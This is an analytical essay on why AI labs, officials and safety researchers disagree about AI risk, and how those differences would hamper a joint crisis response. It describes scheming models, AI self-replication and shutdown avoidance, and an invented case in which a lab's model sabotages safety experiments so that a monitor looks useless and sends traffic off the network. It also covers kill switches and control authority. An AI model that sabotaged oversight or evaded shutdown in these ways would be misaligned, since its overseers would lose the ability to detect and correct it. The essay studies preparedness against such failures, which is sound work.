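Lab leaders need investors and customers. Elected officials want economic growth and votes, and security agencies want better tools than their adversaries have. Safety researchers often depend on donors who worry about AI. Each group could be saying what serves its interests, which would explain most of their apparent disagreement about AI risk.

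The changing positions of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are a common example. The Future of Life Institute has compiled his public statements. In Senate testimony in 2023, he urged lawmakers to introduce federal licensing and external audits. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier support for licensing, because a licence is a form of government approval. By September 2026, he was again calling for regulation and for independent tests before release.

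OpenAI's interests could explain this history well, but so could changes in Altman's beliefs. Licensing in 2023 would have burdened newer competitors more than OpenAI, which was already ahead. By 2025 a new administration was removing rules, and in 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alternatively, Altman could have grown more relaxed as millions of people used chatbots without disaster, and then become alarmed when OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

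The Associated Press story on ABC News examined what the labs might gain from warning about AI risk. Its sources suggested that the companies wanted to influence the rules before the midterm elections and to look like cautious market leaders before listing their shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as military AI, which is already used to kill people. In Hürriyet Daily News' version of the story, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), the market analyst Harrison Rolfes argued that the leading companies were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

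Shoker's criticism applies better to some warnings than to others. The story lists uncontrolled hacking among the issues overshadowed by talk of distant threats, but Marks cited those same hacking incidents as a reason for concern. Also, no statement could count against the marketing theory if reassuring statements are meant to please customers and alarming ones to please investors.

People can also act against their beliefs without being dishonest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this to labs that may want a general slowdown but would be worse off slowing down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote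 in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Nolan reports that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra nine days earlier. Pachocki's warning may have been entirely sincere, since competition would have pushed OpenAI to continue either way.

Officials who are suspicious of the labs mostly suspect them of exaggerating what their models can do. Some of the national security practitioners complained that companies "keep saying 'everything is possible'" while their models fail badly in security work. They linked this to the government's lack of technical expertise, which leaves it paying "exorbitant prices" to a few firms and vulnerable to companies that put profit before the public interest. Several wanted the government to fund more research into AI's limitations.

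The venture capitalist and presidential adviser David Sacks makes the opposite accusation. He has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which implies that people profit from exaggerating the danger. A lab would struggle to answer both kinds of critic, because talking up either its models' abilities or their dangers sounds like marketing.

Many safety researchers also distrust the labs. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan told reporters in September. Chan had just published a paper with Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so researchers can distrust the labs without hostility or even much disagreement about the risks. Researchers have their own interests too, but summit attendees leaned slightly towards fewer resources for misaligned AI, which would be surprising if the field depended on fear of it for funding.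 However, attendees who work on other risks might benefit from such a shift.

### Telling a belief from an interest

A statement is better evidence of belief when the speaker gave something up to make it. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). It is therefore hard to argue that his warning was meant to raise the company's value, though a sincere warning can still be wrong. The anonymous signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" gave up much less, but they also gained no public credit.

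The same test applies to companies. By late September, OpenAI had paused training twice in three months. How much we can infer from this depends on how long the pauses lasted, what OpenAI lost by pausing and whether competitors caught up. A short pause after an embarrassing incident could be good public relations.

Comparing private and public statements would also help, because if executives exaggerated the danger to impress investors, they should sound calmer in private. Coxon reported the opposite. She wrote that many executives tone down their language for the press but "express fear privately" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). The employees who spoke anonymously to Mills were also worried. Both accounts come from people who chose to talk to the public or the press, and these people may not be typical. Even so, the accounts suggest that interests explain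 when companies issue warnings better than they explain why their staff are afraid.

Anthropic's stock market listing is another test, because warnings meant to help sell shares should fade now that the sale is over. Amodei repeated the call for pacing when the company went public, and in November a spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead. It is too early to conclude much, because insiders often have to wait months after a listing before they can sell their own shares.

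Researchers could also follow people who change jobs. Paul Christiano, for example, has worked in all three groups. He joined OpenAI's board in September and wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". If someone's estimates stay the same as they move between a company, a non-profit and a government, their employers' interests probably aren't producing those estimates. Researchers would have to compare the same person's estimates before and after each move, because people also choose employers who share their views.

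Confidential forecasts with a reward for accuracy would reduce the incentive to exaggerate. Nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, so the questions would have to concern nearer events, such as how many times models will break out of test environments in the coming year. If lab staff, safety researchers and officials gave similar forecasts in private while arguing in public, that would be strong evidence that they were arguing because of their interests. Large differences between the private forecasts would suggest that the groups really expect different things.

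## Whether argument and briefing bring views closer

Where the groups actually expect different things, explaining their reasons to one another might bring their views closer. Several projects have tried this with AI researchers, forecasters and legislators. So far, argument has changed experts' beliefs very little, although there is some evidence that people learn what their opponents think. The results are easy to misread because success could mean that people use the same words, hold the same beliefs or know what the other side believes. An engineer and an official could adopt one definition of loss of control and still disagree about how likely it is. They could also keep disagreeing but predict each other's reactions accurately, which might be enough for them to coordinate in an emergency.

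### Short readings and a public talk

Experts who know the safety literature tend to worry more. Field found that 15% of respondents familiar with scalable oversight thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Reading about safety may cause this worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it.

Field's survey included a small experiment. Respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random, between their two sets of ratings. One text, by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained the alignment problem. Another was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and a third was Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in general. The fourth, a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or extinction, served as a comparison.

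Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the dramatic text had much the same effect as the Wired article. Field takes this as a sign that people hold their worldviews firmly. The small change may also reflect a weak test, since the reading took less than five minutes and only about 22 people would have read each text. Some readers understood the argument but rejected the evidence for it, including one who complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

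A live event had a clearer effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the probabilities that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave, before and after the event, for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

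The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that overstates the change, because respondents chose from seven wide ranges and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times.

Most of the change in estimates came from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so the event moved them further apart.

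The study has serious weaknesses. The speaker co-wrote it, no comparison group heard a different talk, and people answered right after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree. They also reported their prior knowledge only after the event, and those who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew before. Still, the pattern matters for officials, many of whom are new to the subject. A single briefing might change their views considerably, in whichever direction the speaker argues. It might also make them more confident in those views, since confidence rose most among the newcomers at Harvard.

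### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The most thorough attempt to reconcile views was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI, including safety researchers, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, on which each person had to summarise the other's view.

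The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

| Measure (medians) | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
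| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because six members of the worried group lowered their estimates. Three of them credited the reaction of governments and the public to the release of GPT-4, and only one clearly cited a better understanding of an argument. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the worried group (2.4%).

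Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their accounts of their opponents' views mostly matched what the opponents wrote. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics had missed one of the worried group's main arguments, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The researchers also compared the lists themselves, whereas a stricter test would have outside judges try to tell a sceptic's own argument from a worried participant's imitation of it.

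The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term danger. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring development at 20%. If that development would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence should raise the estimate to 29.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 25%. The same rule limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

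One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. No question the participants found came close to explaining most of the disagreement.

The two sides were also waiting for different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics gave little weight to theory but said that real demonstrations would change their views. It would be worth asking the same people again after the incidents of 2026.

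More of the disagreement concerned the longer term. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but their estimates of when it would displace humans as the main force in the world differed by four centuries. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction, and they trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did.

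One commenter on the institute's summary doubted that this was a general difference in outlook, because the worried group might trust such arguments only when they are about AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. Ruling out either possibility would require testing the same people on other subjects.

The participants all used the same written definition of catastrophe, so shared wording was not enough to produce shared beliefs. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, supports this by tracing disputes about existential risk mainly to different assumptions about cause and effect, rather than to definitions, facts or morals.

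The project was small, and the institute chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, so people with milder views might have changed their views more. But limited change is common in such projects. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had completed an adversarial collaboration reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

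### What repeated rounds did to the experts' answers

In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues let the experts revise their ratings twice after seeing the panel's answers and the reasons panelists gave anonymously.

The main article doesn't report how much the spread of answers changed from round to round, so it can't show how far the feedback brought people's views together. Any change would also be hard to interpret. The survey filled in people's earlier answers, which made it easiest to leave them alone. About a fifth of the panel didn't finish all three rounds, so the spread could have narrowed just because people with unusual views left.

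In their final answers, the experts agreed on some questions but not others. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. When the median rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of cases met this standard, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of that difference comes from the scale, because a median of 5 out of 5 means that at least half of the experts chose 5, which makes the 60% requirement easier to meet there than in the middle.

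On severity, experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements, and suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience gives little reason to expect adversarial collaboration to resolve them, though it could reveal the assumptions behind them.

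### What a parliamentarian's signature shows

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, began trying to persuade British parliamentarians directly in late 2024. By May 5, 2026, 125 had signed its statement, including 32 from the devolved legislatures. Only about three of its staff worked on this full-time. These figures come from an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on a draft of the assessment.

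Of the politicians who met with the campaign and weren't already supporters, about 48.5% signed afterwards. This is an impressive rate, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who decline. The campaign held slightly more than 160 meetings, which at that rate would have produced about 78 signatures, so dozens of people probably signed without a full briefing first.

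The statement's wording also limits what a signature can show. lgonza describes it as recognising the risk of extinction from AI, but the statement's only sentence about extinction reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for reducing that risk. Someone who disagreed with them could still accept that sentence as true. The statement then says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It doesn't define superintelligence or explain how it would cause this harm.

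*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports two reasons why Luciana Berger, a leading supporter in the House of Lords, backs ControlAI's campaign. She called superintelligence an existential risk, but she also objected to Britain's complete reliance on American and Chinese models and wanted serious investment in British AI. That investment would conflict with the campaign if Britain tried to build its own frontier models, but not if the money went into specialised systems. The article also treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, so readers could support the campaign while picturing much less capable systems than ControlAI has in mind.

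Signatories' later actions are better evidence of their understanding than their signatures. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed, later argued in his own words that no state has an interest in a technology "that no one can control" (Browne, 2026). In March 2026, eleven MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Sponsoring an amendment takes more commitment than signing a statement, although ControlAI helped to draft the amendment. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had written.

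The campaign has therefore given many politicians a common position, which at least some of them can explain. Nobody has published data on what signatories believed before and after their briefings, or on whether they could describe the views of a lab or a sceptical minister.

### Common texts and their meanings

Participants in a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol agreed on what to do without agreeing on what AGI meant. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and non-profits attended, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), speakers offered three accounts of AGI. One compared it to "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power, another emphasized "deception machines" that would leave governments and armies unsure what was true, and a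 third defined it as a system that could greatly speed up AI research.

These accounts would lead officials to watch for different things, such as lost jobs, disinformation or faster progress inside the labs. Yet participants broadly supported "no-regrets" steps, which would be useful however AI develops, including better planning and more technical expertise in government. This is encouraging, but the organisers wrote the summary and didn't survey participants before and after the meeting. The meeting's rules also barred the organisers from saying who held which view, so readers can't tell whether the lab staff and officials agreed.

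The stated aim of the *International AI Safety Report* is "a shared understanding" of what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The countries listed include China but not the United States. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the report.

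The report gives these groups a common set of risk categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability. An official who reads that a model "malfunctioned" could picture an ordinary software fault, while a safety researcher pictures a system pursuing its own aims. The report explains the difference, but the shared label will mislead anyone who doesn't know the explanation.

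Even the forewords emphasize different purposes. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, writes mainly about understanding risks. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, hopes a shared understanding will build trust and help people adopt AI, and the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, stresses fair access to data and computing power. According to a disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its writers or the governments that supported it. The disclaimer probably made it easier for so many people to contribute, but it also means their participation isn't evidence that they share beliefs.

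Short incident descriptions, like the anchoring vignettes discussed earlier, could test whether the text gives lab staff and officials a common vocabulary. If both groups sorted the descriptions into the report's categories the same way, that would suggest they share an understanding of what the categories mean.

### Rehearsing a crisis

Crisis exercises can test whether people know how others will act. The Federation of American Scientists lists wargaming among its policy options, including for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with firms including OpenAI and Microsoft. The agency drew on the exercise for a January 2025 playbook on how companies and government should share information about such incidents.

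A playbook can set out who should tell whom about an incident, but it doesn't show whether the participants could predict one another's decisions. Organisers could easily measure this. Suppose the scenario begins like the July 2026 incident, with an outage that a lab's security team treats as routine. Before each stage, lab staff would write down what they expected officials to do next, and officials would do the same for the lab. The organisers would then compare both sets of predictions with what happened. The predictions could become more accurate over the day even if nobody changed their mind about the probability of extinction.

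## Which differences would most obstruct joint action in a crisis

Joint action in a crisis would suffer most from differences that lead people to take opposite first steps and that nobody discovers until those steps begin. By that measure, conflicting beliefs about how AI fails would do the most harm, followed by different standards of proof for a warning sign and different limits on acceptable risk. The groups could mostly postpone arguments about whether a model counts as AGI or how likely extinction is. This ranking is a judgement, because nobody has yet seen all three groups handle a serious AI emergency together. The closest evidence comes from crisis exercises and the disputes of summer 2026.

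### Where a response could go wrong

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides an emergency into detection, verification, response and recovery. A finer division helps when several institutions have to act together. Someone has to notice a problem, classify it, notify others, settle who has authority, act, check that the action worked and stand down.

Standards of proof matter most when people first notice a problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since proposed seven indicators. One is scheming, in which a model appears aligned while covertly pursuing misaligned goals.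 People who accept this indicator must still decide how many odd results amount to scheming. A safety researcher who thinks a missed warning could be fatal might act after two, while a manager who has seen many false alarms might wait for twenty.

Beliefs about how AI fails have their largest effect on how people classify an incident. In 2025 the research organisation RAND ran the same crisis exercise four times with different people, 50 in all, including 17 current or former US officials. They played senior officials advising the president on an unattributed cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but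 if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks.

The exercise compared beliefs about the cause rather than professional groups, and the published description of the players mentions officials and analysts but no lab staff. It still suggests what could happen if a lab and a government began with different suspects. The players also had the advantage of a shared meeting where a facilitator made them discuss attribution. By contrast, Anthropic said the White House never raised its suspicion of a China-linked group when the two discussed the June export-control order.

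Definitions matter most for notification, because a duty to report usually depends on how an incident is defined. Gruetzemacher counts an incident as loss of control only if AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Somani and colleagues use the term when oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A model that sabotages research but that staff could switch off in a minute would not meet Gruetzemacher's definition but might meet Somani and colleagues' broader one.

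*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakens a claim in their national security case for a system. Staff could report an event before they knew its cause. A company might still choose not to report an incident that harms no outsiders, since it faces less pressure to disclose it. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on this point and warns that the public may see only "the tip of the iceberg".

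The next two steps, settling who has authority and acting, raise legal questions as well as differences of belief. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, notes that lawmakers want kill switches but have left unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The right action also depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that allow a quick reset for accidents, like trading halts on a stock exchange, and deliberate measures against a hostile AI that escalate until someone verifies that they have worked.

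Checking that the threat is gone and ending the emergency response are easy to neglect because the visible danger has passed by then. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original danger, since a hostile system might have left dormant copies elsewhere. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked a subset of their respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, whether operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and none was highly confident. People who accept less risk will need to be surer before they switch a system back on.

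### Two days in an invented case

Suppose a lab uses an unreleased model to run much of its research, and an intelligence agency is already watching a foreign group that wants to steal the lab's work.

At 8 a.m. on Monday, a researcher notices that several safety experiments run by the model have failed, each in a way that makes the same monitoring tool look useless. The researcher repeats two of them by hand, and both succeed. By 11 a.m. the head of the safety team wants to suspend the model. The research director asks for eight more repeats first, because a suspension would stop most of the company's work and the cause could be an ordinary bug. They agree to wait, but neither says how many successful repeats would justify a suspension.

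At 2 p.m. the agency sees unusual traffic leaving the lab's network and classifies it as a foreign intrusion. At 4 p.m. an official phones the lab's head of security and asks the company to change nothing that an intruder might notice, so that the agency can keep watching. The official can't say why because the information is secret. The head of security has heard about the odd experiments and assumes that the intruder tampered with them. At 5 p.m. the head of security tells the safety team that the government knows about the "compromise". The team thinks this refers to the model, when the official meant the network.

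At 8 p.m. the company's lawyers discuss whether to report the failed experiments. Nobody has been hurt, and California's 15-day reporting deadline is far off. The lawyers send the agency a short note about "a research integrity issue". An official files it as possible data theft, and the model keeps working overnight.

By 6 a.m. on Tuesday, six of the eight repeats have succeeded. The safety team now wants to suspend the model immediately. If the model is the saboteur, every extra hour gives it time to do more damage or hide what it has done, and it may learn about the investigation because it can read the company's messages. At 7 a.m. the agency repeats its request to change nothing, because a sudden shutdown would show any intruder that somebody is watching.

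The chief executive spends the morning trying to find out whether the agency's request is an order. It isn't, but the officials who answer the phone aren't sure. The company could have switched off its own model at any time. At 1 p.m. the safety team and the agency join the same call for the first time. An outside safety researcher asks each side what it thinks is happening and what it fears would go wrong if the other acted first. Within an hour they agree to suspend the model and present the outage as scheduled maintenance, which an intruder would probably consider routine. They could have done this on Monday afternoon if either had known what the other suspected.

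At 3 p.m. the model goes offline and the strange traffic stops. The agency concludes that the intruder was scared off, and the safety team concludes that the model was sending the traffic. Each group thinks its explanation has been confirmed, so nobody looks for evidence to tell the two explanations apart until 9 p.m., when an engineer traces the traffic to one of the model's own tasks. That makes an intruder less likely, but somebody outside could still have been directing the model.

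At midnight the research director asks to restart the model because a competitor is about to announce a new one. The agency has no objection, since the network now looks clean. The safety team wants to check everything the model has written, which could take weeks. At 8 a.m. on Wednesday the model is still off, and nobody has written down what finding would allow the company to restart it.

The model ran for 28 hours after the safety team first wanted to suspend it. The disagreement over proof accounts for the first 19 hours, and the clash between two theories of the cause accounts for most of the rest. Differences over the definition of AGI didn't affect the outcome, and differences over the chance of extinction probably didn't either. But this case is invented, so it can't prove that those differences are harmless. If the model had already copied itself to servers abroad, for example, the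 main problem might have been finding someone with the legal power to act.

### Ranking the differences

Four conditions make a difference more obstructive: it leads to opposite first actions, it stays hidden until somebody acts, people can't settle it within hours, and somebody has an interest in maintaining it. The table scores each condition 0 if it is mostly untrue of a difference, 1 if it is partly true and 2 if it is mostly true.

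| Difference | Opposite first actions | Hidden until action starts | Can't be settled in hours | Held in place by interests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure models | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Standards of proof for a warning sign | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Acceptable risk | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Meanings of loss of control and alignment | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| p(doom) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Definitions of AGI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

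Differences in failure models would most obstruct joint action because actions based on one model can defeat those based on another, as in the RAND exercise. Secrecy and legal caution can stop each side from telling the other what it suspects, and the evidence that would settle the matter may take days to collect. Differences in interests matter somewhat less because good evidence could persuade both sides, even though a company would rather be the victim of a foreign attack than the maker of a faulty model, and a security agency exists partly to find foreign attackers.

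People's standards of proof determine whether they act or wait, but few people say in advance how much evidence they would need, so differences in these standards tend to stay hidden. They are easier to settle than differences over failure models, because a person in charge can set a standard in minutes if everyone accepts their authority. Pausing costs a lab money, which gives it a reason to demand more proof. However, OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm suggests that labs may accept a low standard for a short pause.

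Differences over acceptable risk matter less for the first action, because people with different limits could all accept a brief pause. They matter much more when the choice is drastic, such as shutting down a service that hospitals use, or when a company wants to restart a suspect model. Interests have the most influence on these decisions, because a company bears much of the cost of a shutdown, while outsiders may bear most of the harm from continuing. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, reports that Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to shut down a model only when it was poised to kill more than 50 people. Such a rule would not have covered the sabotage in the invented case unless someone could show that it would lead to deaths.

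People who understand "loss of control" or "alignment" differently can take different actions without noticing the confusion, as happened with "compromise" in the invented case. One question often clears this up. Reporting rules may give a company some reason to prefer a narrow meaning, but this is unlikely to matter once people describe what the model did.

Estimates of p(doom) are very hard to change, as the eight weeks of debate between worried experts and sceptics showed. But people usually state them openly, and someone whose estimate is 1% and someone whose estimate is 50% could both want to suspend a model that sabotages research. Definitions of AGI matter even less in the first two days of a crisis, because responders can describe what a model can do without deciding whether it is AGI.

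Dropping one test changes the middle of the ranking more than the ends:

- Without opposite first actions, acceptable risk ties with failure models for first place.
- Without hiddenness, the same two tie for first, and disputed meanings fall below p(doom).
- Without the test of settling things within hours, standards of proof tie with failure models, disputed meanings tie with acceptable risk, and p(doom) falls to last.
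- Without interests, the order stays the same and the tie between standards of proof and acceptable risk disappears.

Failure models therefore rank first or tie for first in every version, and neither p(doom) nor the definition of AGI reaches the top three. But the scores are rough, and adding them up gives the four tests equal weight. Someone who expects people to say early on what cause they suspect could give failure models a 1 for hiddenness, which would produce a three-way tie for first.

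The ranking also applies only to an emergency lasting a few days. Over several years, p(doom) and definitions of AGI could matter a great deal because they affect which laws governments pass and whether governments prepare for an emergency.

### Acting together for different reasons

People can take the same action without sharing a theory. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how participants in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When an abstract question divides them, they move to a more specific one. The lab and the agency in the invented case did this when they stopped arguing about the cause and agreed on scheduled maintenance.

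The RAND players found similar common ground in several "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever had launched the attack, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance because decision-makers have little time to negotiate in a crisis.

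Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also found more agreement on specific rules than on general principles. Practitioners were deeply split over how much catastrophic risk to accept, yet 96% agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% agreed that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. People can support both rules whether they fear a hostile AI or a faulty one.

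These results are encouraging, but a rule against doing something is easier to agree on than a choice between two actions. Everyone can refrain from giving AI control of nuclear weapons at the same time, but a lab must either suspend a model or leave it running. Support was also lower for restrictions on other uses, with 67% backing a ban on autonomous cyber operations and 56% backing one on lethal autonomous systems that act without human authorisation. Congress may also be less willing to restrict other uses. In July 2026 a Senate committee approved a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions, but left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

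Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using incompletely theorized agreements to unite researchers worried about AI's present harms with those worried about its long-term dangers. They recommended such agreements for urgent problems where the underlying disagreement looks intractable. Many emergencies fit that description. But they warned that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out when the parties would stop agreeing. A vague agreement, such as "act responsibly", can also hide the dispute, and it would have been useless to the lab and the agency. They could follow "take the model offline at 3 p.m." because it was specific.

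In a crisis, an agreement to suspend a model is most likely to break down over when to restart it, because people who suspended it for different reasons will want different evidence first. The agency in the invented case was satisfied when the network looked clean, but the safety team wasn't. They could have reduced this problem by agreeing on restart conditions when they agreed on the suspension.

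Different views can also prevent a serious mistake. In the RAND exercise, the players learned a week later in the scenario that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. If everybody had blamed China from the start, the government might have been preparing for war with a country whose help it now needed. Disagreement is therefore most useful while people are classifying an incident, provided they say what they suspect. It becomes more harmful once somebody has to act, and useful again when they check whether the action worked.

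### Whether missing authority matters more

Many practitioners would say that practical and legal problems are a bigger obstacle than differences in ideas. When asked about the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response, 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% chose coordination between government and companies.

Some legal and practical obstacles to joint action would remain even if everyone agreed about what was happening. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operator. If companies didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Even then, officials might struggle to find the hardware, and backup generators could keep it running.

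California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, points out that the US has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. One proposed remedy is a government-wide centre for advanced AI risk. The Federation of American Scientists suggests modelling it partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to bring intelligence, planning and policy together.

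However, the survey results separate authority from ideas less clearly than they seem to, because a response can be slow either when people lack legal powers or when they can't agree on what they are seeing. In the invented case, the company had all the authority it needed to suspend its model but still took more than a day. The June export-control order came quickly, but that doesn't show whether the danger justified it.

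New powers also need triggers, and defining them revives the same disagreements. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that officials consider capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that emergency shutdown systems are already standard at refineries and chemical plants, where they halt a process when a hazardous condition appears. A refinery can define that condition as a pressure or a temperature, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a model is sabotaging research. According to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, three shutdown proposals in California and Congress, none of which had become law as of November 23, 2026, assumed that someone could recognise an imminent catastrophe.

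If an AI has spread to other people's computers, or its developer refuses to act, a lack of authority is likely to be the bigger obstacle. If the model is still inside a cooperative lab, conflicting theories and standards of proof are more likely to cause delay. One rule could help with both problems. It would let an official order a suspect model offline for 48 hours on fairly weak evidence, but require much stronger evidence to extend the order. That would give people time to find the cause before they had to agree on it, although it would also let officials interrupt a company's work on a suspicion that turned out to be wrong.
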